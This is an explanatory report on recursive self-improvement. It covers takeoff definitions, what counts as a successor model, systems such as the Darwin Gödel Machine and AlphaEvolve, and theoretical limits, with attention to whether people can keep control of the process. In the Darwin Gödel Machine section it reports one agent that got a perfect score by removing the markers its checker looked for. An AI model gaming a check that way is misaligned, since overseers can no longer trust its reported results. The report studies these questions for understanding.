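# AI systems that build better AI systems, and whether people can control the takeoff

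## How AI systems are built, and what takeoff means

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could help to build a better AI system, which could help to build a still better one. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit: a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better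 than the last at intellectual work, including AI research.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many people leave out this condition when they quote him, as the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) does in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but Gizmodo reprinted it.

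Good's passage raises the questions of whether a machine can repeatedly improve on its own design, and whether people can control the process by checking and adjusting each step while it runs. A yes to the first does not settle the second. Good wanted the first ultraintelligent machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it. But he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" It would be hard for people to check designs whose principles they could not guess.

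### From research idea to working system

Good also expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and present-day AI takes that form. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its behavior depends on a set of numbers called weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. A training program, rather than a person, sets them. It starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the network performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further.

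The other main ingredient is compute, the computing power used for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses: experimental compute for testing research ideas, training compute for making the model, and inference compute for running it. Chips a lab assigns to one use are unavailable for the others.

Work on a new model starts with research ideas, such as changes to the network's layout, the training procedure or the data. A good idea lets a lab reach the same ability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this algorithmic efficiency, defined as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. By their figures, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Genewein,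 Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, put the yearly gain from algorithms at about threefold, from better hardware at 1.5-fold per dollar, and from rising investment at 2.5-fold. The product is a little over eleven, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

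Most ideas fail, and testing each one in a full-size training run would be too expensive, so researchers try them on small models first. They measure how the error falls as model size, data and compute grow, fit a curve called a scaling law, and use it to predict the error at the size they plan to build. Genewein and colleagues describe such curves as highly predictive over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. An idea that helps a small model may do little for a large one, so researchers can't be sure it works until the full-size run.

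Training begins with a large run called pretraining. The model predicts each fragment of a huge body of text and code from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. Over weeks or months on many thousands of chips, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

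Post-training turns that raw model into something useful. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method works well for mathematics and programming because a program can check the result. During post-training, developers also do most of their work on how the model should behave, including what it should refuse.

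A model alone only produces output. Developers wrap it in a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that works in a harness towards a goal over many steps is an agent. For example, an agent might run a program, read the error message, edit the code and run the program again. Engineers can improve a harness in days without changing the model's weights, and the same model may then do noticeably better work.

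Testing nominally comes next, though in practice developers test throughout. They measure ability on benchmarks, look for dangerous skills such as hacking, and try to provoke misbehaviour. They also often put one pretrained model through several rounds of post-training and release each result separately. Then people use the model, and a lab's own researchers are among the first. If it writes code or runs experiments for the next model, the last stage feeds into the first, and this link is central to the subject of this report.

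### Where a takeoff starts and ends

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined its speed by the time between the first near-human-level AI and one that far exceeds people in almost all areas. Both endpoints are vague, and the measured speed depends on where they are set.

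The starting point of a takeoff is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind define it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are strong in some areas and weak in others. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy defines AGI more strictly, as AI that could readily perform about 100 per cent of cognitive tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as adding that it must do them as well as a human professional. A system that meets Davidson's definition would already have passed AGI by DeepMind's, so the same history would have a later start and a shorter takeoff under his definition. This report uses the DeepMind definition unless a forecast uses another.

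Genewein and colleagues use the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for the far end of AI capability. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

Training a model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it, which is one reason to expect AI progress to speed up early in a takeoff. Davidson's illustration, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces, assumes a training run of 10^32 arithmetic operations over four months. Four months is about 10^7 seconds, so the hardware performs about 10^25 operations a second. If the lab then uses a tenth of that hardware to run AI researchers, and each needs 10^16 operations a second, it can run 100 million of them at once. The inputs are guesses, and 100 million researchers may well get in each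 other's way or wait for chips, but a lab able to train such a system could still run plenty of copies.

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience, sorted takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). He had control in mind when he drew these distinctions. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let people test each somewhat stronger system in turn. The labels are not standard. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, so a six-month takeoff is fast by their definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

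In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined the speed of takeoff by economic growth rather than by how long takeoff lasts. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise the takeoff is fast. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, or any growing economy that doubled in a year would automatically count as a slow takeoff.

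Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards, since doubling output in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy was doubling roughly every 15 years, which is growth of under 5 per cent a year. AI Impacts searched historical estimates for cases where output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, based on sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be the first such case in about five thousand years.

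His definition is about how smoothly growth picks up, though people who hear "slow" tend to think of duration. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, with no point much higher than the point a millimetre away, but still very steep. AI progress could likewise be continuous and very fast. A discontinuity is a single advance that lands far above the trend. Katja Grace, the researcher whose definition the survey quotes, measures its size by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain.

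A smooth takeoff might arrive sooner than a sharp one. The blog post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* explains that if progress is smooth, moderately capable systems already help to develop better ones, whereas in a sharp takeoff that help comes only near the end. It is clearer to use "fast" and "slow" for a takeoff's duration, which affects how long people have to respond, and "smooth" and "sharp" for its shape, which affects how much warning they get.

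World output may also give that warning too late, because AI could improve a great deal inside a few laboratories before factories, shops and hospitals changed much. One commenter on the same post assumed short timelines, software-driven progress and no deliberate slowdown, and did not expect world growth to reach even 25 per cent a year before AI was far beyond human ability. In that case, Christiano's measure would show very little until the takeoff was nearly over, even if the AI systems had improved smoothly.

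### What "recursive self-improvement" has meant

The term goes back to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in the 2000s for a "seed AI" that would understand and rewrite itself. People now use it for quite different things. According to a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, they agree only that it involves models' abilities feeding back into the improvement of models. METR identifies three usages.

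For some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback qualifies. This is the loosest definition, and nearly every technology meets it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, uses Google as an example of a feedback loop that exists but is far too weak to matter. If Google makes searching 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend half a per cent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time. Its next improvement then comes about 1.0005 times as fast.

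Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate. METR gives the example of Lambert, who requires growth faster than exponential. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly describes the process as self-amplifying once a small gain in AI research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress. The paper treats this threshold as a property of the whole research system, including people and computers, rather than a particular level of intelligence, so the system could reach it while humans still do part of the work.

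In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Clark used the term more loosely in his newsletter that same month. In a passage quoted in Cunningham's survey, he distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI labs.

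The last two usages differ, but they are easy to conflate, as Good does when he writes "unquestionably". AI could do all of the research while progress slowed because the remaining ideas were harder to find, and progress could accelerate while people still did work that machines could not. Because usages differ, two writers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Cunningham and colleagues drop it as a technical term for this reason. They ask instead whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems suffice to speed up progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

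Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) more broadly, for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. He includes AI that edits its own files and AI that builds a separate system, whether the gains fizzle out or explode. His usage is more practical, provided that each claim includes the share of the work that people still do. Here, RSI therefore means AI improving AI in rounds, where the gains of each round help with the next. Self-sustaining acceleration has the meaning that Cunningham and colleagues gave it. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI ability driven by AI improving AI, although they reserve that phrase for ability that goes to infinity in finite time.

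## What counts as a successor

"AI improving AI in rounds" could describe a program that edits its own files or a company that uses one model to help train the next. Training the next model produces a second system rather than changing the existing one, so somebody has to decide whether the new system replaces the old. That decision gives people a natural point for a check.

A successor is a new AI system, separate from the one that built it or helped to build it, and meant to be more capable. To apply this to real systems, call the older one A and the newer one B. B is a successor of A if all of these hold:

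- B's model has newly trained weights, stored separately, so that A and B can run side by side.
- A did at least some of the work of building B.
- B's builders, whether people or AI, mean it to be more capable than A over a broad range of work that includes AI research.

The last condition is about intention because training runs sometimes disappoint. If B turns out no better than A, it is a failed successor.

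Self-modification is a change that a running system makes to its own weights, code or tools without producing a separate system. An agent that writes itself a better search tool and goes on using it has modified itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts this as recursive self-improvement, provided the system keeps the change and uses the revised version in later rounds. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses the term for an AI that creates a separate, better one. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which draws on economics, similarly describes an AI that improves itself by building a better one to replace it. This serves the original AI's goal as long as the replacement pursues that goal more efficiently.

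### Hard cases

A lab that runs a million copies of a model gets far more work done, but the copies aren't successors, because they have the same weights and are no better at the work. A model that is equally capable but needs less compute isn't a successor either, though it can still speed up research a good deal, because the lab can run more copies of it on the same chips.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually on a narrow set of examples. If a law firm fine-tunes a model to draft contracts in its house style, the result has its own weights but isn't a successor, because the firm didn't intend it to be more capable in general. A model B made by heavily post-training model A is harder to classify, because it starts from A's weights instead of random ones but may still be much better than A at programming and research. B counts as a successor if A helped to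 make it. Excluding such models would leave out many that labs release as new, since several releases often share one pretrained model.

A new harness around the same model can also make an agent noticeably better, and the old agent may have written that harness. The two agents can run side by side. Whether the new one is a successor is partly a matter of convention, but in this report it doesn't count as one, because the weights hold most of what the system can do and a better harness mainly lets the agent use more of it.

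A model that people build with AI help counts as a successor, so calling a model a successor doesn't indicate how much of the work the AI did. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as "when AI systems help train their successors", and the leading labs already meet that definition. Anthropic's stricter definition rules out human help, and nobody had met it as of June 2026.

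### What gets improved

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving agents, split an agent into its model and its harness. The agent works in an environment, meaning the tasks it faces and the rules they follow. They add one more part, the improver, which proposes changes, evaluates them, selects some and applies them. One round of improvement then has this form:

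new target = improver(old target, feedback)

An AI system can improve a single piece of output, the model, the harness, the environment or the improver itself. Improving only the output leaves the system unchanged. A model that criticises and redrafts its own essay ends up with a better essay, but its next first draft will be no better than the last.

A lasting change to the model or harness matters more, but it may not make the improver any better. The target could then improve ten times, and the tenth improvement would be no easier than the first. Many current systems work this way, according to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026): they keep their changes but don't alter the procedures that generate and accept changes. A successor can break this pattern because B can take over A's work as the improver in the next round.

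The harness is the quickest part of an AI system to improve. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, notes that researchers on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that leave the model frozen. In one of its examples, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that still help on held-out benchmarks. Such a loop never produces a successor, however good its results, because the model stays the same.

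A model can also produce training data for its successor. In a method called STaR, which Liu and colleagues include in their survey, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, and further training on those makes the model more likely to reason that way. Then the cycle repeats. In a later method, Absolute Zero, the model also makes up the problems, and its answers are checked by running code. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models that reason at length before answering already produce better training data for the next generation in this general way.

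A better training method, such as a change to the network's layout, helps only when somebody trains a new model. Better chips take longer to help, because a factory has to make them first. To improve a model's weights, an AI usually has to improve the data or the method and then train again, so nearly every way of producing a successor requires a training run.

Genewein and colleagues group the possibilities into three mechanisms: AI that improves code and designs, AI that improves data, and improvement through many agents working together. Their "designs" include chips, which Liu and colleagues do not list as a target.

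### Who chooses the goal, does the work and judges the result

Liu and colleagues also classify systems by the source of their feedback, which may be people, the environment (as when a program passes or fails its tests), or another AI that grades the work. The most autonomous systems also revise their own evaluation methods as they gain experience. This classification covers evaluation well but doesn't specify who chose the goal or who did the work.

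*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by 35 Chinese researchers, classifies AI more by who makes the decisions. Some of the researchers are at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), AI at Level 1 carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2 it finds its own weaknesses and chooses the remedies. By Levels 3 and 4 it also decides what to learn next and how to adapt once people are using it. A Level 5 system can redesign the whole improvement process.

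The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels. About three quarters fell into Levels 1 and 2, and about 29 (5.9 per cent) reached Level 5. The levels are based on the kind of decision the AI makes, so a small experiment can reach Level 5. The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open problem.

People can also keep a good deal of control at Level 5. They may still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases. A lab could therefore reach Level 5 without meeting Anthropic's definition of RSI.

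Conitzer ran into the same ambiguity in October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. His working group was supposed to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI, but first had to settle what RSI was. One question was whether it counts if people still do some of the steps, which he thinks already describes current practice. Another was whether it counts if the AI does everything and people only supply hardware and approve each proposal. That case worries him more, because people might go on approving steps they no longer understand.

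*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) concludes that any claim about RSI should state how much people are involved and at which points. It helps to ask separately who sets the goal, who does the work and who judges the results, since a lab can hand one of these to AI and keep the others. An expert named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. By Yang's account, AI had taken over much of the work by the summer of 2026, while people still set the goal and judged the results.

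### Four real systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic researchers in 2025, is a programming agent that rewrites its own harness. It keeps an archive of agents, which starts with just one. In each round, the program picks an agent from the archive to study tasks it failed and edit its own code. The edited agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, it joins the archive and can be picked in later rounds (Li, Li and Li, 2026). Agents with mediocre scores stay too, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to one that does. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

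Only the harness changed, for example through better tools for editing files, while the underlying language model stayed the same. The results were judged by benchmark scores. Liu and colleagues add that the rules for searching and for accepting new agents can stay fixed as well. This is still RSI in a limited sense, because earlier edits shaped the agent that makes the later ones. The developers tested whether that mattered by having the original agent make all the edits, and the scores rose less. But the process produced no successor, because it produced no new weights. The judging could also be exploited. In a side experiment on whether agents make up tool results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for.

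AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, works on almost any program whose results a computer can score. Gemini models propose changes, an automatic evaluator runs each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more proposals. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one routine used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. It has also improved production chip circuits. The Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve stayed fixed during this work, and people chose the problems and decided how to score the answers. A more capable Gemini model trained with the faster routine would be a successor by the definition above, but a rather weak example, because AI's contribution was to make the training slightly faster.

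Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, applies a similar loop to the training method. A programming agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The agent can repeat this all night. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports 700 experiments on Karpathy's own training code. Karpathy says about 20 of the changes also helped a larger model, and together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. He set the goal and the measure of success, and the agent chose what to try. The agent itself never changed, and the models it trained were far weaker than it was, so they weren't successors.

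Conitzer got a similar result with much less effort. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch in its environment, and it did so from that single prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many, apparently with some success. The AI did nearly all the work and much of the judging. The new model had its own weights, but there was too little compute for it to match the AI that built it.

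In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a leading model built for programming, and called it "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI said its staff had used early versions to find bugs in the training, manage the deployment and analyse test results. *The Recursive Loop* describes the model as a tool in the engineering process, with people making the decisions at every critical point. People kept control of the goal and the final judgement, but the weights changed, and the finished model counts as a successor of the early versions that helped build it.

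In these examples, AI had the most freedom when it worked on a harness or a very small model, and much less when the result was a true successor. The examples all date from May 2025 to November 2026, as the labs steadily delegated more of the work to AI.

### Seed AI and the Gödel machine

Early writers on recursive self-improvement mostly pictured one program rewriting itself, as Yudkowsky did with his seed AI. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), his definition required the changes to increase the program's capacity to improve, and better performance on tasks was not enough.

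*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) likewise distinguishes recursive self-improvement from weak self-improvement, and both from self-modification, which need not make a program better. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, shows how weak self-improvement stops producing gains. An optimising compiler run on its own code may produce a faster compiler, but running the faster one on the same code produces the same compiler again in less time.

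In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the idea a precise mathematical form, the Gödel machine. It starts with a description, in formal logic, of its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things are going. One part of the program carries out its tasks while another searches for a proof that switching to some particular new code now would give higher expected utility than continuing to search. When the machine finds such a proof, it switches. Because continuing to search might turn up a better rewrite, the machine won't simply take the first small gain. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

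Proving that a change to a complicated program will help in the real world is close to impossible, and "Darwin Gödel Machine" gives this as the reason for replacing proof with testing. The system it describes is still among the closest to the older idea of a program that rewrites itself, since it edits its own code, but it cannot change the language model that supplies most of its ability.

Work on full-scale models has moved further from the Gödel machine. A model can't read its own weights and rewrite them as a programmer would rewrite source code. New weights come from training, which involves many agents, people and chips, and usually produces a separate model. The evidence of improvement is also weaker. A Gödel machine's proof would hold in every situation that its starting assumptions describe correctly, whereas a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, and somebody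 still has to judge whether the improvement extends to anything else.

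## Whether a system can build one better than itself, and go on doing so

Good got from a machine that can design better machines to an explosion in a single sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke that sentence into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to name the premise they reject. He uses three levels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

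1. There will be AI before long, which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was that people, or the machines themselves, might not want to build the next system. His conclusion is about what would happen if nobody intervened, so it allows for people stopping the process at any stage.

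He gave two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one. The second is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. Still, he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The premise that it will arrive within centuries looks much more plausible now than it did then.

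### Extendible methods and the proportionality thesis

Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is the standard way to make human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because even a very faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because once a training method yields a system at some level, engineers can usually improve the algorithm, add data or train for longer, as labs have done with successive generations of language models. It would be quite a coincidence if intelligence had a ceiling exactly at the human level, or if people could create intelligence up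 to that level and no further, though a critic could still argue for either.

The argument that AI+ leads to AI++ uses mathematical induction. Let AI₀ be the builder of the first AI+ system, AI₁, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. If each system in the sequence can build another that is more intelligent by at least δ, then AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and after enough rounds the sequence reaches AI++. The only difficult part is the assumption that each system can do this. Chalmers derives it from what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

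The total gain depends heavily on that thesis. If each system is 10 per cent better than its builder, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as capable as the original. Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis could fail, in which the gains halve from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. Every system in that sequence still builds a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. So evidence that a machine can build a better machine isn't yet evidence for an explosion.

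The numbers also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps the logarithm of the first, on which it fails. But he shows that the argument doesn't depend on the notion of intelligence. It requires some ability G such that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it, and an ability H that people care about and that rises when G does. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of scientific reasoning. For recursive self-improvement, the natural choice of G is skill at AI research. A system could then become far better at AI research without becoming much better at, say, making peace. Chalmers would call this a correlation obstacle.

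A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. It defines a superteacher as someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". In his reply to 26 commentators, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers suggests why the parody fails. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not turn out pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and pupils' brains set a limit that no teacher can remove. AI designers can change the learner as well as the lessons, so the parody doesn't refute Good. But it has the same form as his argument, so that form alone can't establish his conclusion.

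### Getting out more than went in

Some critics argue that a system can't build one better than itself even once. Their most rigorous argument comes from information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If program P prints program Q, then Q's complexity can't exceed P's by more than a small constant, because P is already a program that produces Q. Any data P reads while running counts as part of P. In this sense, a program can't output more information than it and its inputs contain.

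*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, by Roman Yampolskiy, reports a proof by Mahoney that limits how much information a long sequence of self-improving programs can gain. Suppose that each program writes the next with no outside help. Reproducing the nth program then requires only the first program and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. A million rounds of self-improvement would therefore add about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text. Yampolskiy infers that such systems could gain very little knowledge in practice.

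The bound is correct, but algorithmic complexity is a poor measure of what a program can do, because it ignores running time. A short program containing the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play would choose perfect moves, but it would not finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules and random weights, played against itself, and within a day was beating Stockfish, then a leading chess program. Its algorithmic complexity had barely increased, because anyone with the original code and the same random numbers could in principle regenerate its weights, but it had learned to find good moves quickly. Arthur Samuel of IBM had seen the same thing on a smaller scale in the 1950s, when his draughts program learned to play better than he did.

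AI research also draws on outside information, since models read new data and run experiments, and people correct them. Chalmers gives a similar answer to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers replies that this holds for a program that draws only on its own resources and digital inputs, but a system that can observe and manipulate physical processes may not face the same limit. A system may not need a higher class to become more intelligent, either. If human thought is ordinary computation, then a mouse and Einstein belong to the same class, so intelligence can vary widely within it.

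Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. This argument relies on two different meanings of "can". By the same reasoning, nobody could learn French, since anyone who learns it was already capable of speaking it. The proof shows only that a self-improver had the potential to improve.

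John von Neumann began to think about a physical version of the problem in the late 1940s. Machines made things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduced and evolved into more complicated ones. He concluded that there is a critical size. Below it, "complication is degenerative" (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*), and each machine makes a simpler one. Above it, a machine can make others as complex as itself or more so.

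His design for a machine above the threshold has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, a copier, which duplicates tapes without interpreting them, and a controller. The machine also carries a tape that describes these three parts. The controller first has the copier make two copies of the tape. The constructor follows one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. The offspring can then do the same. If the machine has an extra component, also described on the tape, and a random error alters that part of the description, the offspring inherits the change and passes it on.

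Von Neumann's design shows that copying without loss is possible, so no general law makes products simpler than their makers. But the descendants improve only if something sorts good changes from bad ones. Von Neumann never gave the critical size as a number, and he described complexity loosely, as "the potentiality to do things", so nobody can calculate whether a given AI system is above that size.

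Natural selection is the clearest case of a process with no intelligence producing a great deal of it. The environment supplied the information by determining which variants survived. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in using this as evidence about AI. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and since observers exist only where that luck occurred, people's existence is weak evidence that the process is easy. Chalmers took this objection seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. But the objection concerns how hard the feat is to repeat, and evolution's one success still proves that it is possible.

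### Judging a design that nobody understands

A designer also has to recognise a better design when it has one. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and Yampolskiy suspects that any system complex enough to redesign itself may likewise be too complex for itself to understand, and that the gap may widen as it improves. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron in the tall tale who pulled himself out of a swamp. A complete model of the system would fill its memory, leaving no room to record the results. The designer would also have to test for intelligence above its own level, and there is barely any science of how to do that. Rice's theorem in computer science shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some non-trivial property such as being very intelligent.

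These are real difficulties for a designer that relies on understanding, but checking a result is often far easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, while recovering them from the product may take years. Someone who plays chess badly can still see which of two programs won. Samuel could tell that his program was beating him without understanding its strategy. Developers compare trained models in much the same way, by measuring how well each predicts text it hasn't seen, and this test takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

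Rice's theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, but a particular program can still have a useful test, and Yampolskiy accepts that systems built for a specific goal avoid the problem. Chalmers makes a similar reply to Igor Aleksander, who thought that a superhuman machine would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers argues that machine learning and artificial evolution can reach intelligence by routes quite different from the human one, so people who use them needn't know how their own minds work.

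Developers can't always easily check whether one system is better than another. Yampolskiy asks which program is the improvement if one is better at chess and the other at poker. Developers can settle this by choosing a mix of tasks, but the result is only as good as the mix. Some AI research has quick, objective checks, such as whether a training routine runs faster. In other research, nobody knows whether an idea was good until after a full-size training run, or for years.

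In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on answers that a program can verify, and doubts that the other abilities needed for self-improvement will follow. He describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could engineer the experiments, but they persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Newer models may do better, but there is no easy way to check a choice of research direction, so this is a plausible place for a self-improving system to get stuck.

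Zhang and colleagues turn the demand for self-understanding into a precise conjecture, starting from Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938. The theorem guarantees that for any procedure f that always finishes and turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f means "simulate this program for a fixed number of steps", then e simulates itself. With one added part that evaluates the simulation and another that changes the code accordingly, the program outputs a new program that can do the same. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure, and they call that requirement the introspection threshold.

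Two theorems support the conjecture. The first is that a program with this structure can become any other program through a finite series of modifications. The second is that any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite all of itself must contain a full description of itself and an interpreter that turns the description back into working code, much like von Neumann's tape and constructor. The paper acknowledges that neither theorem guarantees that the changes make a system better. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement.

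They judge that present-day language models fall short of the threshold, partly because there's no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights. They are careful to call this an assessment of the models' design, which doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. For successors it matters less than it might seem. A model that helps to train another works on code, data and weights that lie outside it, and it no more needs a description of itself than Samuel needed a diagram of his own brain. The necessity theorem applies to a sealed program that can rewrite every part of itself, which is not how labs produce new models. (Proving that a successor can be trusted is a harder problem, with limits of its own.)

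### Training on a model's own output

When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare words, facts and styles can disappear permanently. Shumailov and colleagues described this process, called model collapse, in 2024. Suppose a word appears in one document in a thousand, and a model that has learned this frequency generates a thousand documents to train the next model. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the word, in which case the next model never learns it and can't pass it on. According to Zhang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a very small share of a model's own output in the training data can cause collapse, after which adding more data stops helping.

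Models that revise their own answers have a similar problem. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, they stopped improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback their reasoning often got worse. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks up into noise. Running many agents doesn't automatically help, because a loop that is supposed to amplify improvements needs variety, and copies of one model share the same training.

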